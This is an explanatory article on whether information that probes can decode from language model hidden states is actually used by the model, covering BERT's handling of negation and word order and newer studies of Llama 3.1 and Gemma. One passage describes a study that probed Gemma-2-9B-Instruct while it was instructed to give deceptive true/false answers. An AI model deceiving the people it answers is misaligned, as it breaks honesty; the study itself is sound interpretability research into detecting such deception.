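# Encoded but Not Used: What Language Models Contain and What Their Predictions Depend On

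## What it means for a model to contain information and to use it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words based on the surrounding text. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. Since about 2015, researchers have trained small classifiers on these numbers to find out what information they contain. The classifiers can often recover a word's part of speech or the verb a noun belongs to, and sometimes whether a statement is true. But a classifier is a separate program, so its success doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on the same information. For example, the numbers might encode that a subject is singular even though the model doesn't use that information to choose the verb.

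### BERT and its hidden states

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a network trained at Google to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. The network is a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, and every layer recomputes that vector by mixing in information from the vectors of the other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation, and has 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. After the last layer, an output step turns the hidden state at a gap into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

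For the main training, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the network's weights so that it predicted the originals. The task follows the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s. Because the model was trained on this task, researchers can test it without further training by writing a cloze prompt such as "A robin is a ___" and checking which words get high probabilities.

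Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It usually adds a single output layer, but it also changes all the model's existing weights. A result about a fine-tuned BERT may therefore not hold for the pre-trained BERT.

### Encoded

The sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), can illustrate both definitions. Let h be BERT's hidden state at the blank in some layer. Let Z be the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", which is singular. Let y be BERT's output, the probabilities it gives to "opens" and "open".

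Z is encoded in h, or decodable from it, if a classifier, called a probe, can predict Z from h. Researchers run the model over many sentences, save h and the correct label for each one, train the probe on some of these pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. Many probes are linear: they multiply each number in h by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The model's weights stay fixed, because a model that kept learning could rearrange its hidden states to suit the probe. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT's weights for this reason in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

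A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to label named entities (people, places, organisations) from BERT's hidden states, and it was right on 93.5 per cent of words. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1 per cent. Their probe for whether a word begins a phrase scored only 85.1 per cent, but this was a larger improvement over guessing, which would have scored 59.3. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews stricter baselines. Some researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, and it does surprisingly well. Others train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise more than information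 in the hidden states. Information therefore counts as encoded only if a probe can decode it more accurately than a suitable control allows.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the probe may have been too simple or had too few examples to learn from.

### Used

The model uses Z if changing only the Z-content of h changes y. For the boy with the keys, testing this means changing h to encode a plural subject, without altering anything else in it, and then running the remaining layers. If BERT's preference shifts from "opens" to "open", its prediction depended on the number encoded in h. This kind of change, made inside the model during a run, is called an intervention, while a perturbation is a change to the text itself, such as shuffling the words or adding "not".

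Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines use slightly more strictly, requiring the model to do worse at the task when an intervention reduces the information about Z. Counting any change in y as use has the advantage of also covering cases where the model was already wrong. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, calling an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can find it but the model does not rely on it.

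Lasri and colleagues also point out that later layers can only use information about Z that is already in h, since no computation can create information about Z that its input lacks. Information must therefore be decodable in principle to be used, but it can be decodable without being used. In practice, probes can also fail to recover information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which are built like BERT but take images as input, on an object-counting task. In the middle layers, probes could barely recover the count from the hidden states of the image patches that contained objects, yet replacing those states could change the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the states of these patches, but the states had no influence on the answer. A plausible explanation for the middle-layer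 result is that each patch's state contains only a little information about the total, and later steps combine this information from many patches, while a probe reads only one patch at a time.

There are several ways to intervene. The crudest is deletion, which sets part of the hidden state to zero or to its average value. Another is activation patching, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains using subject-verb agreement. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's activity, and pastes it into a run on "The manager". If this makes the model more likely to predict "are", that component carried grammatical number to the output. A third method changes h until a probe's prediction switches from singular to plural.

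None of these interventions can easily change only whether h encodes a singular or plural subject, because its 768 values also encode many other properties, including, in this sentence, that "keys" is plural. Canby and colleagues set two conditions. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the encoding of Z, and selective if it leaves the encoding of other properties unchanged. They check both with fresh probes that were not used to design the intervention. If the aim is to make h encode a plural subject and a fresh probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If another fresh probe's output for "keys" is the same as before, selectivity is 1. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that changes nothing scores zero overall even though it is perfectly selective. Every method they tried on BERT improved one score at the expense of the other,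 and none was reliable in all layers. Overwriting a property with its opposite worked much better than trying to erase it.

An incomplete intervention can leave enough of Z for the output to stay the same, which makes Z look unused even when the model uses it. An unselective intervention can make an unused property look used by damaging something else the output depends on.

### Two models small enough to check by hand

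Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, h = (a, b), and the rest of the model computes y = 3a. For h = (2, 5), the output is 6. A probe for b can copy the second number and be right every time, so b is perfectly decodable. But changing b to 0 or 5,000 leaves the output at 6, while changing a to 0 makes the output 0. The model therefore uses a but not b. We can't learn this from the probe's accuracy, however high it is, because the probe plays no part in computing y from h.

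A real network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

The example becomes harder if a = b in every sentence a researcher has collected. A probe for b can then average a and b and still be right every time. To erase b, the researcher removes the direction this probe uses, (1, 1), from h. The state h = (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and the output falls from 3 to 0. The model appears to have used b, but the output fell because the erasure also removed a. Canby and colleagues guard against this by training their checking probes on sentences in which the subject's number and the nearby noun's number vary independently.

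In large models, the line between information that is used and information that is not is seldom so sharp. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, with a probe that tells true statements from false ones. They decomposed the model's hidden states into about 16,000 features and removed small groups of them while the model, under instructions to deceive, answered "True" or "False". Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly affected the output flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing groups of the same size that mattered to the probe but ranked low for the output flipped 6 per cent, and removing random groups flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half,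 the gap between the first two kinds of group shrank, with 12.2 per cent of answers flipped for the first and 8.5 per cent for the second. This model therefore used features to different degrees, and even those that mattered mainly to the probe had some effect on its answers, unlike b.

If the rule is instead y = max(a, b), the larger of the two numbers, and h = (1, 1), the output is 1. Deleting only a gives max(0, 1), which is still 1, and deleting only b gives max(1, 0), which is also 1. Testing one number at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, although the rule takes both as inputs and deleting both brings the output to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller discusses it using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

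An unchanged output is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one. If y changes after a clean intervention, y depended on whatever the intervention altered. If y stays the same, the information may be unused, or another cue may have been enough without it. The example also shows that a claim about use covers a range of inputs, since deleting a at h = (1, 0) does change the output, from 1 to 0. Mueller therefore advises researchers to delete components in combination, and also to switch on a component that was off. For example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) immediately reveals the role of a.

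If a and b are two copies of the same fact, a new probe trained after a is deleted will still find the fact in b, which shows that the deletion was incomplete. This check does not help when the cues differ in content. Mueller imagines one neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both of which make the names of countries more likely. In texts with many terms of both kinds, silencing either neuron alone might have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

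It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. According to Mueller, nobody had documented exact overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Contributions usually add up, so each deletion has a measurable effect. However, researchers had found components that take over when another is removed, which produces the same misleading result. Perturbations call for the same caution because a sentence often contains several clues to a missing word. A prediction can stay the same after the loss of a clue that would have been decisive in a sentence with fewer clues.

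### The dispute over BERT

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT and contrasted two sets of findings about syntax. In some studies, probes recovered parts of speech and syntactic roles from BERT's hidden states, and in one, Hewitt and Manning reconstructed which words in a sentence depend on which. But the survey also cited a 2019 study by Allyson Ettinger as evidence that BERT does not "understand" negation and "is insensitive to malformed input". According to the survey, BERT's predictions stayed the same even when Ettinger shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. These are different kinds of evidence, because the first group of studies examined hidden states, while Ettinger changed the text and observed the predictions.

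Rogers and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete, or BERT does not need to rely on that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second more likely because Glavaš and Vulić had found that an extra round of training on sentence parsing made little difference to later performance.

The other claim is that "BERT cannot reason based on its world knowledge". Rogers and colleagues wrote that BERT has a fair amount of such knowledge. Petroni and colleagues had tested it with cloze prompts like "Cats like to chase ___" and found it competitive with methods that rely on purpose-built databases for some types of fact. Rogers and colleagues based the claim about reasoning partly on Forbes and colleagues (2019), who reported that BERT could guess the properties of objects and what people do with them, but could not connect the two. In the survey's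 example, BERT has the information that people can walk into houses and that houses are big, but cannot infer that houses are bigger than people. The survey also cited Zhou and colleagues and Richardson and Sabharwal, who had found that performance drops as the number of inference steps grows.

The survey's limitations section repeats a warning that Tenney and colleagues gave about their own probing results in 2019. They wrote that a pattern may be present even if a probe misses it, and that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They advised combining probes with studies of behaviour. Rogers and colleagues pointed to the more direct alternative of removing a piece of information from the model and seeing whether its performance changed.

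## Negation: BERT's predictions that ignore "not", and what later models do

The negation result that Rogers and colleagues cited comes from Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* (2020). Ettinger gave the pre-trained model cloze tests that used sentences from psychology experiments, without a probe or any fine-tuning.

### Ettinger's test sentences

Psychologists measure which word people expect next in two ways. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it when they finish a sentence without time pressure. The N400 is an electrical response at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is generally stronger for unexpected words. The two measures can give different results. In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues found that the N400 does not adjust for "not". After "A robin is not a", the response was weaker for "bird" than for "tree", although "bird" makes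 the sentence false. Ettinger chose sentences for which the two measures differ because a model that doesn't use all the information in the text should get them wrong.

Two of the three test sets measure abilities other than negation. One has 34 short stories that require common sense, such as working out that a man with red on his face after a kiss wants the woman to stop wearing lipstick. The other has 88 sentences in which two nouns swap roles, so that "served" fits "which customer the waitress had" but not "which waitress the customer had". The larger BERT had an expected word among its top five predictions in 52.9 per cent of the stories and 37.5 per cent of the role sentences. It more often gave good completions a higher probability than bad ones (79.4 and 86.4 per cent), though the difference was often small.

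The third set, NEG-136, tests negation. Its first part uses 18 nouns, each in a sentence with and without "not". Every sentence has two possible endings, one true and one false, which makes 72 items. The second part adds 64 items built from 16 sentences by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, who wrote some to sound natural and others to sound less natural. Ettinger called the set NEG-88 in the preprint, *What BERT is not* (2019), counting each of those 16 sentences once.

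The table shows how often BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. Where the smaller and larger versions differ, the smaller version's result comes first.

| Sentences | Example | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A robin is (not) a bird/tree | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very difficult/easy | 62.5%, 75% | 87.5%, 100% |
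| Less natural | Vitamins and proteins are (not) very good/bad | 75% | 0% |

Random guessing would get about half of the simple negated sentences right. A score of zero means BERT gave the higher probability to the noun's own category every time. After "A robin is a", the larger model's top five words were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". After "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

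The natural sentences are an important exception. BERT ranked the endings correctly in most of them, even with "not". Ettinger thought this was probably because such statements are more frequent in the training data, not because they sound natural. The evidence is thin, since each condition seems to have had only eight sentences (the percentages are all multiples of an eighth). BERT's top words could also contradict each other. The larger model listed "romantic" among its top five both for what a fast food dinner on a first date "is very" and for what it "isn't very".

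Ettinger attributes the failures to BERT's training task. BERT learned to guess missing words, so it picked up the cues that help most with guessing. Almost any noun after "A robin is not a" would make the sentence true, so "not" does little to narrow down the missing word.

### Negated facts and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 42,867 negated sentences. They took the factual cloze prompts of Petroni and colleagues and inserted a negation into each question or template by hand. BERT's top word was "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", with a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot".

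They compared the predictions for each pair of prompts by measuring how often the top word stayed the same and how closely the two complete rankings of possible words correlated. For the larger BERT, the top word stayed the same in between 13 and 54 per cent of cases in seven of the eight groups of facts. The eighth group, dates of birth, had almost no overlap, but the predictions there were often nonsensical. The correlation between the rankings was above 0.84 in six of the eight groups.

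A reviewer asked whether the high correlation between rankings with and without "not" meant anything, since prompts from the same template might always produce similar rankings. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing pairs such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in", where the correct answers differ. For most groups of facts, changing the name altered the rankings significantly more than adding "not" did. This supports their conclusion better than the overlap in top words, which was fairly modest for BERT.

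To find out whether BERT could learn negation, they trained a new copy from scratch on an artificial language. The language had 200 subjects, 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites, and equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30 per cent of the subjects, the training text contained only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the model had to infer the others. It correctly filled in about 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20 per cent of the new ones. After it was fine-tuned to label sentences as true or false, it was right on 100 per cent of the new sentences. The network can therefore handle "not", but the fill-in-the-blank training did not teach it to. The two scores come from different tasks, though, and choosing between two labels is easier than choosing a word.

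Their other experiment added a misleading word, or misprime, before prompts that the larger BERT had completed correctly. The model completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with "Moscow", but when "Kiev?" came first, it answered "Kiev" with near certainty. When the misprime was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly, accuracy on places of birth fell from 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by between about 59 and 99 percentage points in most other groups, and by 30 in the least affected group. Inserting 20 neutral sentences between the misprime and the prompt reduced the effect in most groups but did not remove it. The model's weights were the same throughout, so whatever had let it answer "Moscow" was still there, but one nearby word was enough to outweigh it.

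### Larger test sets

Not all models of the period shared BERT's failure. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) repeated Ettinger's tests on 17 models from six families. Besides BERT, only DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, scored zero on the simple negated sentences. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, scored above zero. Lialin and colleagues warned that the test sets were too small to support strong conclusions about differences between models.

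The simple negation set has only 18 sentence pairs, and Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) estimated its statistical power at 0.01 in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, in this case a difference in accuracy between the two best models. They built two larger sets. For one, they filled a fixed template with nouns and categories from older psychology studies, which gave 770 pairs. For the other, they had GPT-3 write 12,000 sentences and kept 750 pairs after discarding duplicates and errors. The GPT-3 set had a power of 1.00, but the template set, though slightly larger, had a power of only 0.04.

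These figures concern how models rank by accuracy on sentences without "not", and have little bearing on the contrast between BERT's 100 per cent on those sentences and its 0 per cent on negated ones. If BERT had been choosing at random, it would have got all 18 negated sentences wrong about once in 262,000 attempts. But 18 nouns in a single template cannot establish how BERT treats negation in general, and Ettinger's natural sentences show that the result doesn't extend to all negation.

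BERT appeared more sensitive to negation on the larger sets. Shivagunde and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of pairs in which adding "not" changed the model's top word. For the smaller BERT, this share rose from 16.7 per cent on the original pairs to 53.5 per cent on the template set and 35.9 per cent on the GPT-3 set. For the larger BERT, it rose from 33.3 per cent to 53.5 and 40.3 per cent, respectively. They concluded that the small test sets might have skewed earlier findings.

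But the new top word can still make the sentence false. In Ettinger's robin example, adding "not" changed the larger BERT's top word from "bird" to "robin", which counts as sensitivity on this measure. "A robin is not a robin" is false, and BERT still ranked "bird" far above "tree". Shivagunde and colleagues scored accuracy only on the sentences without "not", so their results do not show whether BERT prefers true endings to false ones in the larger sets of negated sentences. The results do show that BERT's output responds to "not" more than it had seemed to, but Ettinger's finding of zero accuracy still holds for the sentences she tested.

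### How Llama 3.1 processes "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of six newer open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral. All were base models, which are pre-trained but not further trained to follow instructions. Unlike BERT, these models read from left to right and predict the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

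The researchers wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and put each pair into four templates, for 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is" should lead to "dog". They compared the model's raw scores, called logits, for the two answers. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities.

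Llama 3.1 gave the right answer the higher score in 95.2 per cent of the positive prompts but only 50.5 per cent of the negated ones. Zhou and colleagues also asked whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction, even if not far enough. They called a model sensitive on a pair of prompts if

score("dog") − score("frog")

was higher with "not" than without it. For Llama 3.1 this was true of 97.4 per cent of pairs, and the other five models ranged from 95.1 to 97.8 per cent. When the researchers averaged the scores of several acceptable answers instead of using one, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts was 54.6 per cent and its sensitivity 98.8 per cent.

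The word "sensitive" has had three meanings so far, and the same predictions can be sensitive in two of these senses but not the third. Suppose a model gives "bird", "robin" and "tree" scores of 12, 10 and 4 after "A robin is a", and 9, 10 and 5 after "A robin is not a".

| Study | What counts as sensitive | The example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger | With "not", the true word scores higher than the false one | No: "tree" has 5, "bird" has 9 | BERT, simple sentences: 0% |
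| Shivagunde and colleagues | The top word changes | Yes: from "bird" to "robin" | BERT, larger sets: 36–54% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The true word gains on the false one | Yes: "bird" leads by 8, then by 4 | Llama 3.1: 97.4% |

In this example, "bird" goes from about 3,000 times as likely as "tree" to about 55 times as likely. This is a large effect, but the model still gets the answer wrong. The third measure is also the easiest to pass, because a shift of any size counts.

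Zhou and colleagues traced the wrong answers to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between token positions. To disable one of attention's many separate units, called heads, they let it draw only on the current token and the first token of the text, a marker with no meaning. Most attention goes to those two positions anyway (79.5 per cent in Llama 3.1), so this is less disruptive than deleting the head's output. When they disabled every head from the 17th of Llama's 32 layers onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. Mistral's rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent.

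The researchers concluded that some heads in the middle and later layers act as shortcuts, promoting words that go with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the sentence contains "not". Without the later attention, accuracy on the positive prompts was already close to normal. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best one for the same prompts. Even with that layer, Llama was wrong on about a third of them.

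An accuracy of about 50 per cent could also mean the model was guessing. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of another model, OLMo 2, saved at different points in its pre-training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. A model merely guessing would have stayed near 50 per cent, so this pattern fits an early bias towards associated words that later learning partly offsets.

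When the model correctly answers "dog", it may do so through suppression or construction. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of suitable answers. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both and traced the process through the network in four steps.

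1. Early attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". A linear classifier could tell from the hidden state there whether the sentence was negated, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4. On its own, this shows only that the information is encoded.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries the result to the last position. Disabling it made accuracy on negated prompts drop sharply, which shows that the model uses this information. Replacing the output of these layers with their output from the positive prompt had a similar effect.
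3. The researchers translated what this attention adds to the hidden state into words. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Another language model, acting as annotator, found words related to the negated phrase among the ten most promoted in more than 80 per cent of examples. It found the original concept among the most suppressed words in more than 30 per cent.
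4. Later layers turn this into an answer. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows".

The evidence is stronger for the first two steps than for the last two. Zhou and colleagues infer from the third step that construction matters more than suppression, but they counted an example if a single related word turned up in any of about nine layers. Counting readable words is also a rough way to compare the two, since suppression could be important without showing up as readable words. For the fourth step, they inspected about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable features that promoted the answer in eight of them.

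Llama 3.1 uses "not" by the definition given earlier, since changing the information inside the model changes its answers. When the model errs, this information still shifts the output toward the right answer, but something else has a stronger effect. The errors are therefore not simply cases of information that is encoded but unused. The earlier experiments on BERT examined only its outputs, so they don't show whether the same was true of BERT.

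### Questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested assistant models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. This produced 105,048 pairs of questions, about half of which they reserved for testing.

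They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, then checked whether it gave the same answer with the negation added. Across eight models, the share of repeated answers ranged from 37 per cent for Gemma 3-27B to 71 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent. When models changed their answers, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city. Like the test by Shivagunde and colleagues, this one checks whether the answer changes, but it comes closer to measuring accuracy, because if the first answer was the correct capital, almost any other city is a true answer to the negated question.

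The study does not report whether the models could write out a chain of thought before answering. This could make a large difference, because a model that first writes that Madrid is the capital can then look for a different city. The experiments on the models' internals examine the computation at the end of the prompt, before any answer appears, so they can explain mistakes in immediate answers but not how often a model would make them after reasoning.

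The fairness of the questions is also debatable. People seldom ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and someone who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and say "Madrid". Other questions are stranger, such as "What is by no means the color of the clean shirt?" Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to filter the questions and told it to judge grammar, not naturalness. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240, but they did not measure how people answer such questions, so part of the 37 to 71 per cent may reflect a charitable reading of an odd question. Ettinger's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since BERT scored 0 per cent on simple negated sentences but at least 87.5 per cent on natural ones. Still, "Madrid" is a false answer to the question as written, and a true one is easy to find. The test shows that these models often fail to follow the literal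 wording, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they misread "not" in ordinary use.

### Why the original answer survives

Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3-12B. In cases where the model had successfully changed its answer, adding "not" shifted the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question. When they subtracted the average shift from the hidden state in a middle layer, Gemma went back to its original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

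After this shift, they found three changes in the later layers:

- Some attention heads read less from words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads read more from words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Certain neurons promote particular members of that category, such as "Paris".

To test whether these components mattered, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values without "not". Gemma then gave its original answer in 56.3 per cent of cases. The reset moved the balance between the original and the new answer 35.2 per cent of the way back, compared with 2.2 per cent for random components.

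The neurons tend to favour the same few answers whatever the original answer was. Paris, for example, is a correct answer when the question is which city is not the capital of Spain, but a wrong one when the question is about France. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53.2 per cent of cases when the favoured answer differed from the original, and in 34.2 per cent when they were the same. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people use the original meaning to decide what to exclude. The model instead weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured one, which may be the same answer.

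When the model repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the changes in 606 failures. When they removed what five heads contributed from those words, the model still gave its original answer in 94.9 per cent of cases. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons alone reduced this to 58.6 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 57.6 per cent.

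Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A direct test did not support the explanation that models retrieve such answers more strongly, which makes them harder to suppress. In all four models, the selected heads contributed no more to the original answer in failures than in successes.

The researchers also devised a training method based on the idea that the effect of "not" is correct in direction but too small. For each word, they compute a target score:

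target = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

Suppose "Madrid" scores 20 and "Paris" 14 without "not", and 18 and 16 with it, so the model still predicts "Madrid". With β = 3, the targets become 14 for "Madrid" and 20 for "Paris". The method picks the smallest β that gives a new answer the same lead the old one originally had, so confident answers need a larger correction. After training on one benchmark, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 96.6 per cent of that benchmark's test cases, up from 58.1. On the other five benchmarks the figure rose from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent, and accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. The targets came entirely from the model's own scores, with no correct alternatives supplied, so its response to "not" already contained most of what it needed to find another answer.

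### Competing shortcut or weak correction

Zhou and colleagues agree with Yoon and colleagues that "not" affects the computation even when the answer is wrong, and both groups locate the effect in nearly the same place in Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 14 was crucial in the base model. Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the average shift had its largest effect at layer 13 in the version trained to follow instructions.

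Zhou and colleagues disagree with Yoon and colleagues about what goes wrong afterwards. Zhou's group argues that the model processes negation correctly, but a separate shortcut then overrides the result. Their best evidence is that accuracy improves when they disable attention in the late layers. Yoon's group argues that the negation process itself is faulty, and that it may weaken the original answer too little or even promote it. Their best evidence is that amplifying this process changes many of the wrong answers.

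Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the category to avoid and suggests alternatives such as mammals. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not name the city to avoid, so the model has to retrieve it, and the question does not suggest any particular alternative. Construction should therefore help more with the first kind of prompt, while the second depends more on suppressing a retrieved fact and on which cities the model tends to predict.

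The two accounts may also describe some of the same components. A head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" despite "not" is a case of weak suppression for Yoon and colleagues, but could equally be a shortcut head on the other account. In both cases, the model gives the original answer because the support for it outweighs the effect of "not", so removing that support or strengthening the effect of "not" should help. To compare the accounts directly, researchers could disable late attention on the capital questions and amplify the negation process on the amphibian prompts in the same model. Neither study reports that experiment.

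## Shuffled and shortened sentences: when predictions change and when they do not

Ettinger tested BERT on sentences with the words shuffled, sentences cut short, and sentences with subjects and objects removed. Most of these changes made BERT's predictions considerably worse, and Ettinger concluded that BERT uses word order. Rogers and colleagues mistakenly reported that the predictions "were not altered" by these changes, and cited this, along with the negation results, as evidence against BERT's use of syntax.

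### What happened in Ettinger's tests

Ettinger made these changes to the short stories and the role sentences. Each of the 34 stories has two sentences, with the last word of the second missing. In one test, Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence and averaged the results over 100 shuffles. In another, Ettinger cut the second sentence down to the two words before the missing word.

The larger BERT's top guess was the expected word in 35.3 per cent of the original stories. This fell to 17.4 per cent with shuffling, 17.6 per cent with shortening and 10.0 per cent with both. The smaller BERT's score fell from 23.5 per cent to 14.1, 14.7 and 8.1 per cent under the same three conditions. The figures are rough because there were so few stories (35.3 per cent is 12 stories and 17.6 per cent is six), but both models did worse after every change.

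In the role sentences, Ettinger replaced a noun with a generic word, so that "which customer the waitress had" became "which one the waitress had". This tests whether BERT depends on the noun, not whether it depends on word order. The larger BERT had an expected word among its top five predictions in 37.5 per cent of the original sentences, 18.2 per cent with the object replaced and 21.6 per cent with the subject replaced. The smaller BERT's score fell much less, from 27.3 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the object replaced, a difference of one sentence out of 88, and to 22.7 per cent with the subject replaced. The survey's description comes close to fitting only this case. Ettinger suggested that the smaller BERT relies mainly on one of the two nouns, while the larger one makes more use of both.

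Ettinger wrote that both models "rely non-trivially on word order" on the stories. The survey's error may come from a remark in the same paper that BERT still got some stories right after each change. Many of those stories contained a word that gave the answer away, such as "checkmate" for chess or "touchdown" for football.

The role sentences also show that a model's prediction can change even when its top word does not. The larger BERT's top word was "served" both for what the waitress had done to the customer and for what the customer had done to the waitress, but its probability for "served" was 0.6 higher in the first case. Few differences were that large. Putting the nouns in the right order raised the larger BERT's probability for the verb by more than 0.01 in only 43.2 per cent of items.

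### Classifiers that keep their answers

The evidence that a model can do without word order is much better for classifiers, which are models fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They kept only test examples that a classifier had got right, with equal numbers for each of the two possible labels. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and left any other text intact. If a task depended entirely on word order, accuracy should have fallen from 100 to 50 per cent.

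They turned the result into a sensitivity score, where p is the accuracy after shuffling:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and a score of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On RTE, the task of judging whether one text implies another, p was 75.69, so s = 24.31 / 50 = 0.49. The researchers also tried swapping only two nouns. The table gives averages over the three models.

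| Task | Correct after shuffling | Correct after swapping two nouns | Sensitivity to shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% | 0.99 |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% | 0.49 |
| Are these two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
| Do these sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% | 0.32 |
| Is this film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% | 0.32 |
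| Does this passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% | 0.21 |

On the grammaticality task, the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences "unacceptable", which was correct because a shuffled sentence is nearly always ungrammatical. They scored 50.7 per cent because the score compares their answers with the labels of the original sentences, not because they were guessing. The same kinds of network therefore responded strongly to word order when the task was about grammar, but weakly on other tasks.

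For the other tasks, the individual words are often enough to predict the label. A review containing "thrilling" is probably positive, wherever the word appears. In the tasks that compare two texts, Pham and colleagues found attention heads that link matching words regardless of position, such as "marijuana" in two questions about smoking. The classifiers also often labelled a question and its shuffled version as duplicates.

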